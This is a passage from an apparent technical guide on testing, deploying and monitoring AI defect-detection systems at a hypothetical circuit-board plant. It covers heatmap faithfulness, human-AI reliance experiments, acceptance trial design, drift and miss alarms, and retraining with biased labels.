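To find out why, they divided the same score by frequency instead of by pixel. Suppose two neighbouring pixels differ from a good item by 3 and 1. The squared distance is 3² + 1² = 10, and a heatmap assigns 9 to one pixel and 1 to the other. Dividing by frequency instead splits the 10 into (3 + 1)² / 2 = 8 for the change that the pixels share and (3 − 1)² / 2 = 2 for the contrast between them. They found that most of the background's contribution came from high frequencies, meaning fine variation from one pixel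 to the next.

The way software shrinks a photograph affects the fine variation that reaches the model. Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a higher-quality method that also smooths the image, an update that a plant might install without much thought. The share of defective items that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score fell to 0.80. PatchCore's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85. When the researchers added a slight blur at the input, both models did better with the old method than they had without the blur, and they kept nearly all of that performance with the new method.

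The change was made in an experiment rather than a factory. The smoother images also lowered the scores of all items, so resetting the threshold might have recovered some of the lost detections. But an ordinary test under the old method would not have revealed the problem, and the heatmap alone would probably have reassured most people because it mainly highlighted the defects. The frequency analysis suggested what to change, and the experiment showed that the weakness mattered.

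### Models that people can read directly

Some researchers would avoid the problem by using models that need no separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends models whose form people can follow, such as short lists of rules or sums with few terms. She argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model exactly would itself be an interpretable model that could replace the original. If the explanation agrees with the model only 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

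An explanation can also match a system's outputs without showing what drove them. At the board plant, the rule "flag boards from the second line in the afternoon" might predict many of the system's flags because that shift produces more defects, even though the system receives neither the line nor the time. Rudin also objects that heatmaps show which part of an image a network responds to, but not what it does with that part. In her example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog.

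Rudin disputes the usual defence of opaque models, that they are more accurate, for data whose columns have a clear meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she and her colleagues compared algorithms and found that they differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped them find errors in the data. Correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones.

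The bearing study by Vieira and colleagues suggests the same, since a random forest using features chosen by engineers performed better than a neural network on unseen bearings. A forest of many trees is hard to interpret, but an engineer can at least understand its inputs.

Images are a harder case. D2Neighbors matched PatchCore on five kinds of item, but Kauffmann and colleagues chose those five from the 15 in the dataset because D2Neighbors did well on them. Its formula fits on one line, but it compares about 150,000 numbers per photograph, so nobody noticed its dependence on fine variation by reading the formula. Rudin would probably not call such a model interpretable, because she stresses that people can keep only a handful of things in mind at once. She maintains that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but a plant would have to check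 this for its own products.

For sensor data, it makes sense to start with an interpretable model and switch to an opaque one only if the interpretable model misses the pass marks. For images, a compromise is to use a network to measure quantities that engineers can name, such as the tilt of a component or the width of a solder gap, and then apply written rules to those measurements to flag defects. If a customer tightens its limit on tilt, the plant changes one number in the rules. The network could still base its tilt measurement on an irrelevant feature of the image, so each measurement needs its own test. The rules will also miss any defect that the measurements don't cover.

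### What the inside of a network can reveal

Other researchers try to find out what the internal parts of an opaque network respond to, then change those parts. Kauffmann and colleagues did this with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. They used CLIP's features to tell eight kinds of truck apart and found that CLIP treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. When they added a logo to every photograph, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. They then removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text, and accuracy on the photographs with logos rose to 85.0%.

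This method repairs the fault as well as locating it, while a heatmap can only locate it. But the researchers had to identify text as the problem first. The repair would also be harmful in a task that depended on text, such as checking the markings on a board's components. And removing parts of a network can't supply something it never learned. For example, in photographs of people holding fish, CLIP and two other networks responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish.

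An explanation computed from a model's internal values isn't necessarily faithful either. Attention rollout uses the transformer's own attention weights, but it did poorly on MVTec AD, though well on wafer maps. Sparse autoencoders, a newer tool, represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a set of thousands. Researchers name each feature after looking at the images that activate it most. A name such as "glare" is only a hypothesis until they switch the feature off and the model's verdicts change as they would expect if it represented glare.

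No tool can list everything that a large image network responds to, so even if the board plant finds the stickers and removes their influence, the network may still rely on another shortcut that nobody has looked for. Like any new version, the edited network also needs a new acceptance test, on boards without stickers.

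## Testing the operator and the system together

At the hypothetical board plant, a model that passes every test so far can still leave the plant worse off. The system flags about 395 boards a day, 98 of them defective, and an inspector decides what happens to each one. The plant stops a defective board only if the system flags it and the inspector then rejects it, so

joint detection rate = system's detection rate × share of flagged defective boards that the inspector rejects

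With a system that detects 98% of defective boards, the results are (all figures invented):

| Flagged defective boards that the inspector rejects | Joint detection rate | Defective boards leaving the plant each day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.0% | 2 |
| 98% | 96.0% | 4 |
| 96.9% | 95.0% | 5 |
| 95% | 93.1% | 7 |
| 90% | 88.2% | 12 |

Inspectors working without the system find 95% of defective boards. If the system flags 98% of defective boards, the inspector has to reject 95/98, or 96.9%, of those for the two together to match that rate. An inspector who still catches only 95% of the defective boards the system flags would bring the joint rate down to 93.1%.

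The inspector may do better than before, with 395 boards to examine instead of 10,000. But three in four flags are false alarms, and an inspector who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to clear boards quickly. If the inspector clears 10% of the flagged defective boards, the joint rate falls to 88.2%, and the plant ships more than twice as many defective boards as it did before it had the system.

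The opposite mistake is to reject every flagged board, which keeps the joint detection rate at 98% but scraps 297 good boards a day. Whether that is worse depends on what a board is worth. If each defective board that reaches a customer costs €400 and each false alarm costs €2 in inspection time, the inspector who clears 10% of the flagged defective boards costs the plant 9.8 × €400 + 297 × €2 = €4,514 a day and saves at most 297 good boards, or about €15 for each board saved. If a board is worth less than that, the plant would do better to scrap everything the system flags, unless a rule requires human oversight. For an inspector who clears only 2%, the threshold is under €5.

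Operators can err by following a wrong output, which researchers call overreliance, or by rejecting a correct one, which they call underreliance. At this plant, overreliance wastes good boards and underreliance lets defective ones through.

### Three experiments with heatmaps

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland judged photographs of circuit boards in the summer of 2021. The workers averaged 13.8 years of work experience. Each had up to 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 boards, 28 of them defective. All of them saw a photograph of a good board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Twenty-six of them, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap.

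The system measured how closely each photograph resembled photographs of good boards, and the heatmap coloured the areas that differed most. With a cutoff of 90, the system on its own flagged 26 of the 28 defective boards and three of the 172 good ones.

Senoner and colleagues ran the same comparison online with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, and with 288 laypeople, who judged the Siemens boards. In the table, participants follow a correct output when they agree with the system's verdict, and overrule a wrong one when they disagree.

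| Group | Balanced accuracy | Detection rate | Correct outputs followed | Wrong outputs overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens workers, score only | 88.6% | 82.0% | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Siemens workers, with heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| System alone, boards | 95.6% | 92.9% | | |
| Radiologists, score only | 79.1% | 90.4% | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Radiologists, with heatmap | 83.8% | 90.4% | 82.1% | 50.8% |
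| System alone, X-rays | 82.2% | 71.4% | | |
| Laypeople, score only | 81.4% | 66.4% | 92.9% | 65.8% |
| Laypeople, with heatmap | 87.6% | 77.7% | 95.2% | 79.1% |

Siemens workers who had heatmaps did better on every measure than those who didn't, and took no longer, at about five seconds per board. Nearly three quarters of the workers with heatmaps also did better than the system alone.

Most of this gain came from workers overruling fewer correct outputs. The system was right about 195 boards and wrong about five. A typical worker who saw only the score overruled about 13 correct outputs and left fewer than one of the five errors uncorrected. With a heatmap, a typical worker overruled about three correct outputs and left hardly any errors uncorrected. The heatmap thus prevented about ten mistaken overrulings per worker and helped correct about half an error more.

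The score is one number for a whole board, while the heatmap points to a place on it, which is a great help to someone with ten seconds to find a missing component. A plain box around the suspicious area might have worked as well. The experiment shows that knowing where to look helps, but it can't show whether insight into the model's reasoning adds anything.

### Why radiologists overruled fewer errors

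With heatmaps, the radiologists followed more of the correct outputs but overruled fewer of the wrong ones. The drop for wrong outputs was small, at 6.9 percentage points. Each radiologist saw only five wrong outputs, so this amounts to about a third of an error per person. Senoner and colleagues report no statistical test for the drop, but they had expected explanations to have the opposite effect.

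One possible reason is that the heatmaps were made differently. For the circuit boards, the heatmap came from the same kind of comparison as the score. For the X-rays, Senoner and colleagues used Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 network. In the wafer audit by Jia and colleagues, that pairing did no better than a random order of pixels. This doesn't show that the heatmaps were unfaithful on X-rays, but a plausible-looking patch of colour could have made a wrong score more convincing. The workers could also compare the highlighted spot with the photograph of a good board, whereas no such reference exists for a chest.

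Overall, the heatmaps still helped the radiologists. The system classified 45 X-rays correctly and five incorrectly, so the average radiologist made about 14.5 errors with the score alone and 10.5 with the heatmap. Heatmaps would have done more harm than good only if an uncorrected system error were more than about 13 times as harmful as a mistaken overruling. The system alone made five errors, but it missed two of the seven X-rays with lesions. The radiologists missed fewer than one on average but raised many more false alarms.

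### What the Siemens result means for another plant

The workers were experienced, the photographs were real and the task copied one that the factory already used. These are considerable strengths, since most earlier experiments of this kind recruited students or online workers. The researchers excluded eight of the 56 workers, six for running out of time, but the effect remains when all eight are included. The gain in balanced accuracy changes from 7.7 points to 8.1. Siemens helped fund the research, but the researchers made their hypotheses public before the experiment began.

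The conditions differ from those at the board plant. Of the 29 boards that the Siemens system flagged, 26 were defective, so workers had good reason to take a flag seriously, whereas only one flag in four is correct at the board plant. The Siemens workers also saw every board and could catch defects the system missed, but the board plant's inspector never sees the boards that the system passes.

Each worker took part in a single session of at most 35 minutes, which is too short to show whether people stop checking the heatmap after a month. All the workers saw the same five system errors. Even if they overruled all five, the lower 95% confidence bound on the share of similar errors they would overrule is 55%. Recruiting more workers would not raise this bound, because they would judge the same five boards.

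The Siemens experiment also had no group working without the system, so it can't show how much the system helped the workers. The experiment with laypeople included a further 142 people who worked without any AI. Their balanced accuracy was 72.4%, compared with 81.4% for those with the score and 87.6% for those with the heatmap. All three groups did worse than the system alone, which reached 95.6%.

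### Is the combination better than the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

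The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People alone identified 81% of bird pictures correctly, and with the AI they reached 90%. They recognised only 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong.

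On average, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. The experiments varied widely, and the average includes explanations of every quality, given to doctors, students and online workers, so it doesn't contradict the Siemens result. But it does mean a supplier can't point to explanations in general as evidence that its own heatmap will help.

In over 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that dividing the task this way would often work better, but three experiments are too few to tell.

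Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed up in *AutoAnalysis* with an analysis of 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone, and experiments that divided the work between people and AI showed better results on both comparisons. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also warn that the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Because generative AI differs from circuit-board inspection, the repeated overall pattern matters more for the board plant than the finding on explanations.

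The board plant already divides the work, because the system clears about 96% of the boards without an inspector. On the flagged boards, the inspector can overrule the system, even though it detects more defects than people do. In this situation, the pair usually performs worse than the system alone. The plant therefore has to compare the pair with the system alone as well as with its present inspectors.

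### When a highlight points to the wrong place

An AI system can classify an item correctly but give a misleading explanation. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested this in a simulated chocolate factory. In the first experiment, 30 volunteers from a university's pool had five seconds to decide whether a tray of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. Before each tray, they read whether an AI had classified it as faulty. In half of the AI-supported trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

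The AI was a simulation, so the researchers could choose its mistakes. Of the 90 trays in each half, it missed the fault in nine and raised a false alarm on nine. On nine more it correctly called the tray faulty, but the box surrounded an intact bar instead of the fault.

Averaged over all trays, the boxes reduced errors from 14.3% to 8.7% and decision time from 1.9 seconds to 1.6. But when the box was in the wrong place, people made more errors than they did without any box. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the tray and looked at the real fault less often, which may explain the extra errors. Someone who saw only the averages would have approved the boxes without knowing about this problem.

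The same could happen with circuit boards. The system flags a cracked board, but the heatmap highlights a sound solder joint, so the inspector checks the joint, finds nothing wrong and clears the board. Suppose, using invented figures, that an inspector without a heatmap rejects 97% of flagged defective boards, for a joint detection rate of 95.1%. With a heatmap, the inspector rejects 99% when the heatmap points to the defect but only 70% when it doesn't. If the heatmap is wrong on one defective board in ten, the inspector rejects 96.1% overall, and the joint detection rate falls to 94.2%. That is below the plant's present performance, even though the heatmap helps with nine boards out of ten.

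*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Bansal and colleagues that found the same danger with explanations. Teams that saw them sometimes deferred to the AI without examining its suggestions. The paper also cites a review by Hemmer and colleagues that found underreliance more common than overreliance. This matches the Siemens workers, most of whose errors came from rejecting correct outputs. A plant can't assume which problem it has, so it needs to measure both.

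### Measuring trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Senoner and colleagues took items from a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Participants rated statements such as "I am confident in the Artificial Intelligence System" and "The Artificial Intelligence System is deceptive" from 1 to 7. To combine such items into one score, researchers subtract the answers to negative statements from 8, so someone who answers 6 on confidence and 2 on deception scores 6 on both.

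The plant can measure reliance from people's behaviour, using the share of correct outputs that they follow and the share of wrong outputs that they overrule. It needs both figures, because an inspector who obeys every flag follows 100% of the correct ones but overrules none of the wrong ones.

An inspector can agree with the system without relying on it, for example when a crack is obvious. A two-step session can separate reliance from independent agreement. The inspector judges a board, then sees the system's verdict and makes a final decision. In an invented example, the inspector is wrong at first about 50 boards that the system judges correctly, and changes to the correct verdict on 40. On another 20 boards, the inspector is right at first and the system is wrong, and the inspector keeps the correct verdict on 12. The inspector therefore accepts good advice 80% of the time and resists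 bad advice 60% of the time.

This method has two drawbacks. People who have to judge first may look harder than they would at work, so the plant should run it separately from the main trial. Also, inspectors at the board plant already know that the system flagged any board that reaches their desk, so the session would need a mix of flagged and unflagged boards.

People's questionnaire answers about a system can differ considerably from how they use it. Siemens workers rated their confidence in the system almost the same with the score alone (4.91) as with the heatmap (4.96), but those without heatmaps were about 4.6 times as likely to overrule a correct output. Laypeople with heatmaps reported much more confidence (5.89), but they followed fewer correct outputs and overruled fewer wrong ones than the workers with heatmaps. A high trust rating from a supplier is therefore useful evidence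 that people like the system, but it does not show that they use it well.

Being watched can also change how much people rely on an AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes a workplace experiment in which workers answered questions and could revise their answers after seeing recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time. When their reliance on the AI stayed private, 24.7% of them were at least as accurate as the AI. When a human-resources specialist could see it, only 18.5% were. The recommendations were no worse in the second case, so the workers were probably worried about how relying on them would look.

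*Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) cites a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people accepted more of an AI's suggestions on harder tasks, even though those suggestions were less accurate. An inspector who is short of time or unsure about a difficult joint may likewise follow a system without trusting it much.

### Designing the acceptance trial

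The board plant needs four sets of results:

| Arm | What the inspector sees | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Present practice | Every board, with no system | Does the system improve on what the plant does now? |
| Flags only | Flagged boards | How well do inspectors handle the flags? |
| Flags and heatmaps | Flagged boards with a heatmap | Does the heatmap help? |
| System alone | No inspector | Does the inspector improve on the system? |

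The plant can calculate the last arm's results from the same boards without extra work. For the first arm, it can reuse the baseline it measured by hiding known defective boards in normal production.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a similar comparison in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly engineering students, formed four equal groups with different levels of support, from a basic alarm display to advice from an AI. Adding one aid at a time lets researchers see which one makes the difference. Few plants have 92 inspectors, and Siemens could find only 56 suitable workers in a whole shift. A small plant can instead have every inspector work both with and without heatmaps, as Müller and colleagues did. Half start with heatmaps and half without, and no inspector sees the same board twice.

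The flagged boards should come straight from the line, so that about one in four is defective. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that their 14% defect rate was higher than workers would normally see and may have changed the workers' expectations. If the plant filled the trial with defective boards to save time, inspectors would learn that flags are usually right and would probably reject more flagged boards than they will at work. After the trial, the plant has to test every board electrically, including those the inspectors cleared, to find out which decisions were wrong.

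The plant can use the same binomial formula as for the model to calculate how many flagged defective boards it needs to show with 95% confidence that inspectors reject at least 96.9% of such boards. It needs 97 if inspectors are allowed no mistakes, or 297 if they are allowed up to four. Inspectors whose true rejection rate is 99% would pass the larger test 82% of the time. The line produces 297 flagged defective boards in just over three days.

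The calculation also shows that the plant's plan leaves almost no margin. Its main customer accepts four defective boards a day, which means that inspectors must reject 96/98, or 97.96%, of the flagged defective boards. The plant assumed that they reject 98%, but proving that a true rate of 98% is above 97.96% would take more than 300,000 flagged defective boards. To have a realistic chance of passing the test, the plant needs a system that detects more than 98% of defective boards or inspectors who wrongly approve well under 2% of those flagged.

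The formula treats every decision as independent, but decisions by the same inspector resemble each other, so the correction for boards from the same production run applies here too. Suppose six inspectors each judge 50 flagged defective boards, and ρ, which measures how alike one inspector's outcomes are, is 0.05. Dividing the 300 decisions by 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, shows that they count as only about 87 independent ones. The plant should involve as many of its inspectors as it can and look at each one's results, since Müller and colleagues found large differences between individuals.

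The test should include known system errors. Ordinary production supplies nearly 300 false alarms a day. Defective boards that the system flags but with the heatmap in the wrong place are much rarer and may be the most dangerous, so the plant has to collect them on purpose. If inspectors reject about 80% of such boards, estimating that share to within ten percentage points takes about 62 different boards. The plant should report the results for these boards separately and spread the boards over several weeks, because showing them all in one session would teach inspectors to ignore the heatmap.

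The trial should reproduce normal time pressure, with inspectors working at their usual pace for a full day with the usual interruptions. The plant should also test a day with an excessive workload, such as when the lamps dim to 75% of their brightness and the system sends about 740 boards to an inspector who has time for 400. An inspector with that many boards to clear may approve some after only a glance, which a trial under comfortable conditions would not show.

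The experiment with the human-resources specialist suggests that supervisors should not see individual results during the trial. Inspectors should know that they are taking part and what the plant will do with the data, but they don't need to know which boards are difficult.

The board plant should repeat the trial with new boards after three and six months, and whenever it changes the heatmap or the threshold. After several months, inspectors will have seen tens of thousands of false alarms. They may have become better at recognising them, or they may have stopped looking closely. Both would make them faster, so the plant can't tell from speed alone which has happened. The problem at the medicine maker, whose quality team approved every risk classification, appeared only after months of use.

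If the inspectors fail, the plant could have a second inspector check every flagged board that the first one clears, rather than look for a better model. If each wrongly clears 10% of defective boards and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both, and the joint detection rate rises from 88.2% to 97.0%. This would add about 307 inspections a day. Their mistakes will probably be related, though, because both would struggle with the same faint cracks, and the second would know that the first had found nothing wrong. Mixing in unexamined boards would hide that information, but the plant would still have to test the two inspectors together.

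## Putting the system into service, watching it and retesting it

A system can pass its acceptance test and its trial with inspectors and still fail on the line, where the lamp, camera and software may differ slightly from those in the tests. The plant can limit the damage by handing decisions to the system in stages and setting the conditions for taking them back in advance.

### From site acceptance to full use

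Buyers of industrial equipment often test it twice. In medicine manufacturing, according to Digital Journal, factory acceptance testing checks equipment at the vendor's site, and site acceptance testing checks it where it will operate. The site acceptance test is especially important for a machine-learning model, because a new camera or an update to the image software can change the model's results, as D'Amour and colleagues and Kauffmann and colleagues found.

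Engineers at the hypothetical board plant run boards from the acceptance test past the installed camera and compare each board's new score with its old one, because a slightly blurred lens may lower many scores before it changes any verdict. They also unplug the camera, switch off a lamp, enter an unknown board code and try to move the locked threshold. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), written for ships by a company that certifies them, recommends similar tests. The operator should check that its staff can halt and override the system, and should test the system in both normal and impaired states. In the sample validation report, the controls must respond within one second and the system must recover from faults within two.

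The next step is silent running, also called shadow mode. The system scores every board, but inspectors don't see the scores and keep checking every board as before. This lets the plant see how the system performs over ordinary weeks of production without its mistakes doing any harm. The plant will probably find that the inspector's workload leaves no room for busier days. If the system only just meets its pass marks, it flags 395 boards on an average day, but by chance alone it will flag more than the inspector's limit of 400 on about two days in five.

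Silent running also needs a way to find defects that both the system and the inspectors miss. Suppose inspectors find 95 defective boards and the system flags 98. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 93 boards will be on both lists, and the estimated total number of defective boards is 95 × 98 / 93, or about 100. But if the system flags every defective board that the inspectors find, the overlap is 95 and the estimate falls to 98, which makes the system look perfect. An electrical test of every board avoids this problem.

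Suppose such a test later reveals every defective board that the system or the inspector has passed. The plant could then use these conditions (all figures invented):

| Step | Who decides | Condition for moving on | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site acceptance | Inspectors check every board | Known boards get the same verdicts as before, and all controls work | Not applicable |
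| Silent running, 20 days | Inspectors check every board | At most 29 misses among 2,000 defective boards, and at most 3% false alarms | A fault in the camera, lamp or software |
| Limited use on one line, 40 days | System and inspector on that line | On average, at most two defective boards a day leave the line | Four or more system misses on two days running |
| Full use on both lines | System and inspector | Not applicable | Six or more system misses on two days running |

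The limit of 29 misses gives 95% confidence that the overall detection rate is at least 98%. A system with a true detection rate of 99% would pass about 98% of the time. The limit of two a day is half of what the plant's main customer accepts from both lines.

Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Operations*, also recommend introducing the system in stages, with thresholds set in advance for each one. Their framework draws on workshops and interviews with organisations including Volvo Group and Swedish public agencies. They treat the thresholds as provisional because people can judge whether a system is worth having only by using it in practice. They therefore give the most weight to evidence gathered after deployment. But a plant that relaxes a threshold after a disappointing result loses the protection that threshold offered. It should record why it made any change and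 apply the new threshold only to new data.

Going back to manual inspection also requires enough inspectors. One inspector with time for 400 boards can't check 10,000, so the plant should keep its other inspectors available and in practice for some time after full use begins. It also needs a place to hold boards waiting to be checked.

Some failures require a response within seconds, before anyone can count misses. Bureau Veritas recommends automatic safeguards against poor or missing input data, performance outside agreed limits and use outside the intended domain. For each of these conditions, the operating company specifies how to detect it, what the system does next and whom it notifies. In an invented example from the guidelines, heavy rain causes radar noise and a false collision warning, so the crew switches to manual control. The board plant could have the system alert maintenance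 when a lamp falls to 85% brightness, and stop giving verdicts when it falls below 80%.

### Monitoring the inputs

Once the system is in service, the plant can monitor its inputs and its outcomes. PIC/S asks for both in its draft annex, where clause 10.3 covers the model's performance and clause 10.4 requires metrics for drift in the input data.

Input monitoring compares recent data with reference data and doesn't require anyone to know which boards are defective. Windmann and colleagues suggest comparing distributions across time windows or following the trend of important features. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one quantity at a time, such as the average brightness of a photograph:

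D = the largest value, over all brightness levels b, of |F_new(b) − F_ref(b)|

Here F(b) is the share of photographs with a brightness of b or less. With n new photographs and m reference photographs, the usual test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time if it sounds when

D > 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

With 500 photographs in each group, the limit is 0.086. With 10,000 in each, or a full day's production, it falls to 0.019. The alarm then sounds if half the reference photographs but 52% of today's lie below some brightness level, though such a small difference probably doesn't matter. Running many tests also adds false alarms. A plant that tests 20 unrelated quantities every day gets at least one false alarm on 64% of days.

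Even a large change can be harmless. In the earlier stress test, dimming the plant's lamps from 100% to 90% lowered the detection rate by only 0.2 points. Yet the photographs taken at those two settings might hardly overlap in brightness, which would put D close to its maximum of 1.

A missed alarm is more dangerous than a false one. If a change affects only a share q of the boards, the true distance between the old and new distributions can't exceed q. Defective boards make up 1% of production, so a change in how defects look can move the distribution by at most 0.01, which is below the alarm limit for a full day's photographs. The system could therefore miss every defective board without setting off the alarm. The test also can't detect a relation shift, such as a customer's stricter standard, if the photographs stay the same.

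Counting flags doesn't solve this either. If the detection rate falls from 98% to 90%, the system flags eight fewer boards a day, but the daily count varies by about 20 in either direction by chance.

### How well input changes predict a decline

Experiments suggest that the size of an input change is a poor guide to how much it harms a system's performance. In the aircraft-blade study by Zhang and colleagues, new lighting and backgrounds hardly affected PatchCore, but a new camera position lowered its score sharply. An input monitor could well have raised an alarm for all three changes. In the electric-motor study, the same increase in load harmed the diagnosis of one fault far more than that of another. Because these were experiments rather than records of deployed systems, they do not show how often such mismatches occur in factories.

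Input monitoring would probably have helped once the medicine maker's risk-classification tool was in service. Comparing word frequencies between the two sites could have shown early on that descriptions from the packaging site lacked terms from the training data.

Most monitoring still concentrates on technical measures such as speed, accuracy and drift, according to a review by Naveed and colleagues that Jönsson and colleagues cite. Jönsson and colleagues want organisations to monitor the effect on the business as well. For the board plant, this means counting the defective boards customers return and the hours inspectors spend on false alarms.

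An input alarm is most useful as a prompt to test more boards from the affected line or supplier for a few days, to find out whether the system is missing more defects. The plant can set the limit for D a little above the largest value recorded on days in silent running when the system performed normally.

### Waiting for the outcomes

Outcome monitoring measures what the plant actually cares about, but someone has to find out which boards were defective. Suppose later electrical tests reveal every missed defect. With 100 defective boards a day, a detection rate of 98% means about two misses a day and a rate of 90% means about ten. If misses occur independently at an average rate of λ a day, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k misses:

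P(k misses) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

An alarm set to sound at six or more misses in a day goes off on 1.7% of days when λ is 2, or about once in 60 days. When λ is 10, it has a 93% chance of going off on the first day. The plant goes back to full inspection only after six or more misses on two days running. Requiring the second day cuts false alarms to about one in ten years, and still gives an 87% chance of detecting the fall to 90% within the first two days.

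A smaller fall takes longer to detect. At a detection rate of 96%, the system misses four boards a day and the alarm sounds on only 21% of days. The plant can add a second alarm that sounds when misses total 23 or more in a week. This alarm would sound falsely about once in 60 weeks and would have an 85% chance each week of detecting the fall to 96%.

These delays begin only when the results arrive. If the electrical test happens a week after inspection, a system whose detection rate has fallen to 90% will miss about 70 boards before plant staff see the first unusual count.

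Testing every board may also cost too much in the long run. If the plant tests a random 5% of the boards that the system passes, it can expect to find 0.1 misses a day instead of 2 at a detection rate of 98%, and 0.5 instead of 10 at 90%. It would then need 20 days to find as many misses as it would in one day of full testing. In that time, a system that detects 90% of defective boards would pass about 200 of them, and the sample would catch only about ten.

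The plant doesn't have to wait that long if it accepts a weaker signal. An alarm that sounds after two or more misses in four days will go off falsely about once in 65 days, close to the original rate. It has a 59% chance of detecting the fall to 90% in the first four days and an 84% chance within eight days.

The Poisson calculation also assumes that the number of defective boards stays about the same. If bad solder paste triples that number, the system will miss about six boards a day even if it still detects 98% of them, and the daily alarm will sound more than half the time. The plant should therefore look at misses and total defects together. A worn nozzle can also cause ten identical misses in a row, which breaks the assumption that misses are independent, but the plant would want to know about it anyway.

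### When the system shapes its own labels

Suppose that the plant stops testing the boards that the system passes. It then records only the defective boards that the system flagged, so the recorded detection rate is 100%, whatever the true rate. If the true rate falls from 98% to 90%, the only change in the records is a drop in the number of defective boards, which looks like an improvement in production.

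Retraining on these records can make the system worse. Suppose a new type of crack affects ten boards a day, and the system flags two of them. The inspector rejects those two, and the other eight enter the records as good. A model trained on these labels learns that four out of five boards with this crack are good. It may then flag none of them, in which case the next set of records will label every board with this crack as good.

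Leaving unchecked boards out of the training data removes the wrong labels but not the bias, because the model would still be trained only on cracks that the previous version could already detect. The random 5% sample helps with both problems. Checking it for 30 days would reveal about 12 of the 240 missed cracks. Each sampled board represents 20, so giving it a weight of 20 in training restores roughly the right proportions, though 12 cracks still give only a rough estimate. The plant can also sample boards that scored just below the threshold, where misses may be more common, as long as it records each board's chance of selection and weights it accordingly.

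Maintenance systems have a similar problem. If a model predicts that a bearing will fail and a technician replaces it, nobody learns whether the bearing would have failed. The plant can partly find out by opening some of the removed bearings and checking them for damage.

Inspectors can also pass the system's errors into the labels. If a heatmap leads an inspector to clear a cracked board, the plant will record the system's correct flag as a false alarm. The plant should therefore label the boards it uses for training or testing with an electrical test, or have them labeled by an expert who hasn't seen the system's verdict.

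### Which changes need which tests

The PIC/S draft requires the model, the system around it and the whole process it supports to be under change control before deployment. It also requires measures to detect unauthorised changes. The board plant could do this by calculating a checksum of the model file, a short code that changes if the file does, each time the model starts. Bureau Veritas is stricter about planned updates and says each one should go through every stage of the life cycle again, from data checks to validation. A change that affects the operating conditions or intended use requires new approval.

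Repeating everything after each small repair could discourage a plant from making repairs. A plant that follows PIC/S can choose the test to fit the change if it justifies the choice:

| Change | Retest at the board plant |
|---|---|
| Retrained or compressed model | Full acceptance test on new boards, stress tests, any formal proofs, then silent running |
| New camera, lamp or image software | Photograph the same boards before and after, and run the full test if verdicts change |
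| New supplier or substitute component | Quick test on about 20 defective boards, then a full test if the supplier forms a new subgroup |
| New board family | Revised statement of purpose and full test of the new subgroups |
| New threshold | Both error rates on boards not used to choose it, plus a check of the inspector's workload |
| Stricter customer standard | Experts relabel the test boards before the plant repeats the test |
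| New heatmap or inspection procedure | Another trial with inspectors |

Testing a new camera on the same boards as the old one makes the comparison much more sensitive. If the old set-up flagged 149 randomly chosen defective boards and the new one flags them all too, the plant can be 95% confident that the new set-up misses fewer than 2% of the defective boards the old one caught.

### Retesting a retrained model

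A retrained model is a different model, so it needs a full test. But reusing the same test boards makes the result less reliable each time. If developers learn which boards a version missed, they can adjust the next version until it catches those boards without getting better at finding other defects.

Using new boards each time avoids this. The plant can collect enough defective boards for a no-miss test from its two lines in about 18 days, provided it also finds the ones the system passes. Where defects are rarer, the plant can keep a sealed test set and tell the developers only whether a version passed or failed.

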